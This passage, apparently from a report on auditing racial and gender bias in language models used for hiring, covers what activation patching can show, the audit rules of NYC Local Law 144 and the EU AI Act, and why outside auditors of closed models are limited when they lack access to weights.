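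Activation patching can show that a model uses race, but people have to decide whether that is fair and should be allowed. Some illnesses are more common in one group, and Ahsan and Wallace point out that forcing equal rates of diagnosis could make a model ignore relevant medical information. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, which is a moral and legal standard.

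### Legal requirements and access to weights

The two best-known sets of rules don't require an auditor to examine a model's activations. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as one reason to test how language models judge CVs. Under the city's rules, an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. The auditor can do this without the model's weights. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, Gemma accepted 62.00% of applicants with Black names and 69.50% of those with White names, a ratio of 0.89. The law sets no minimum ratio.

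Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk. Their providers must examine their data for possible biases, test the system and document the results, including any potentially discriminatory impacts. The documentation must also describe the system's general logic and main design choices. A circuit analysis could support that description, but the Act doesn't require one.

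The Act lets an outside body that has to assess a high-risk system request access to the trained model, including its parameters, if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. But it lets providers of hiring systems carry out this assessment themselves, so an outside body would not normally make such a request.

For a closed model, an outside auditor can therefore usually complete only the first step. Karvonen and Marks measured gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could test their edit only on open-weight models. A similar bias in an open model doesn't establish that the closed one has the same mechanism. The provider could run the internal tests itself and publish them, or give an auditor supervised access to record and change activations without handing over the weights.
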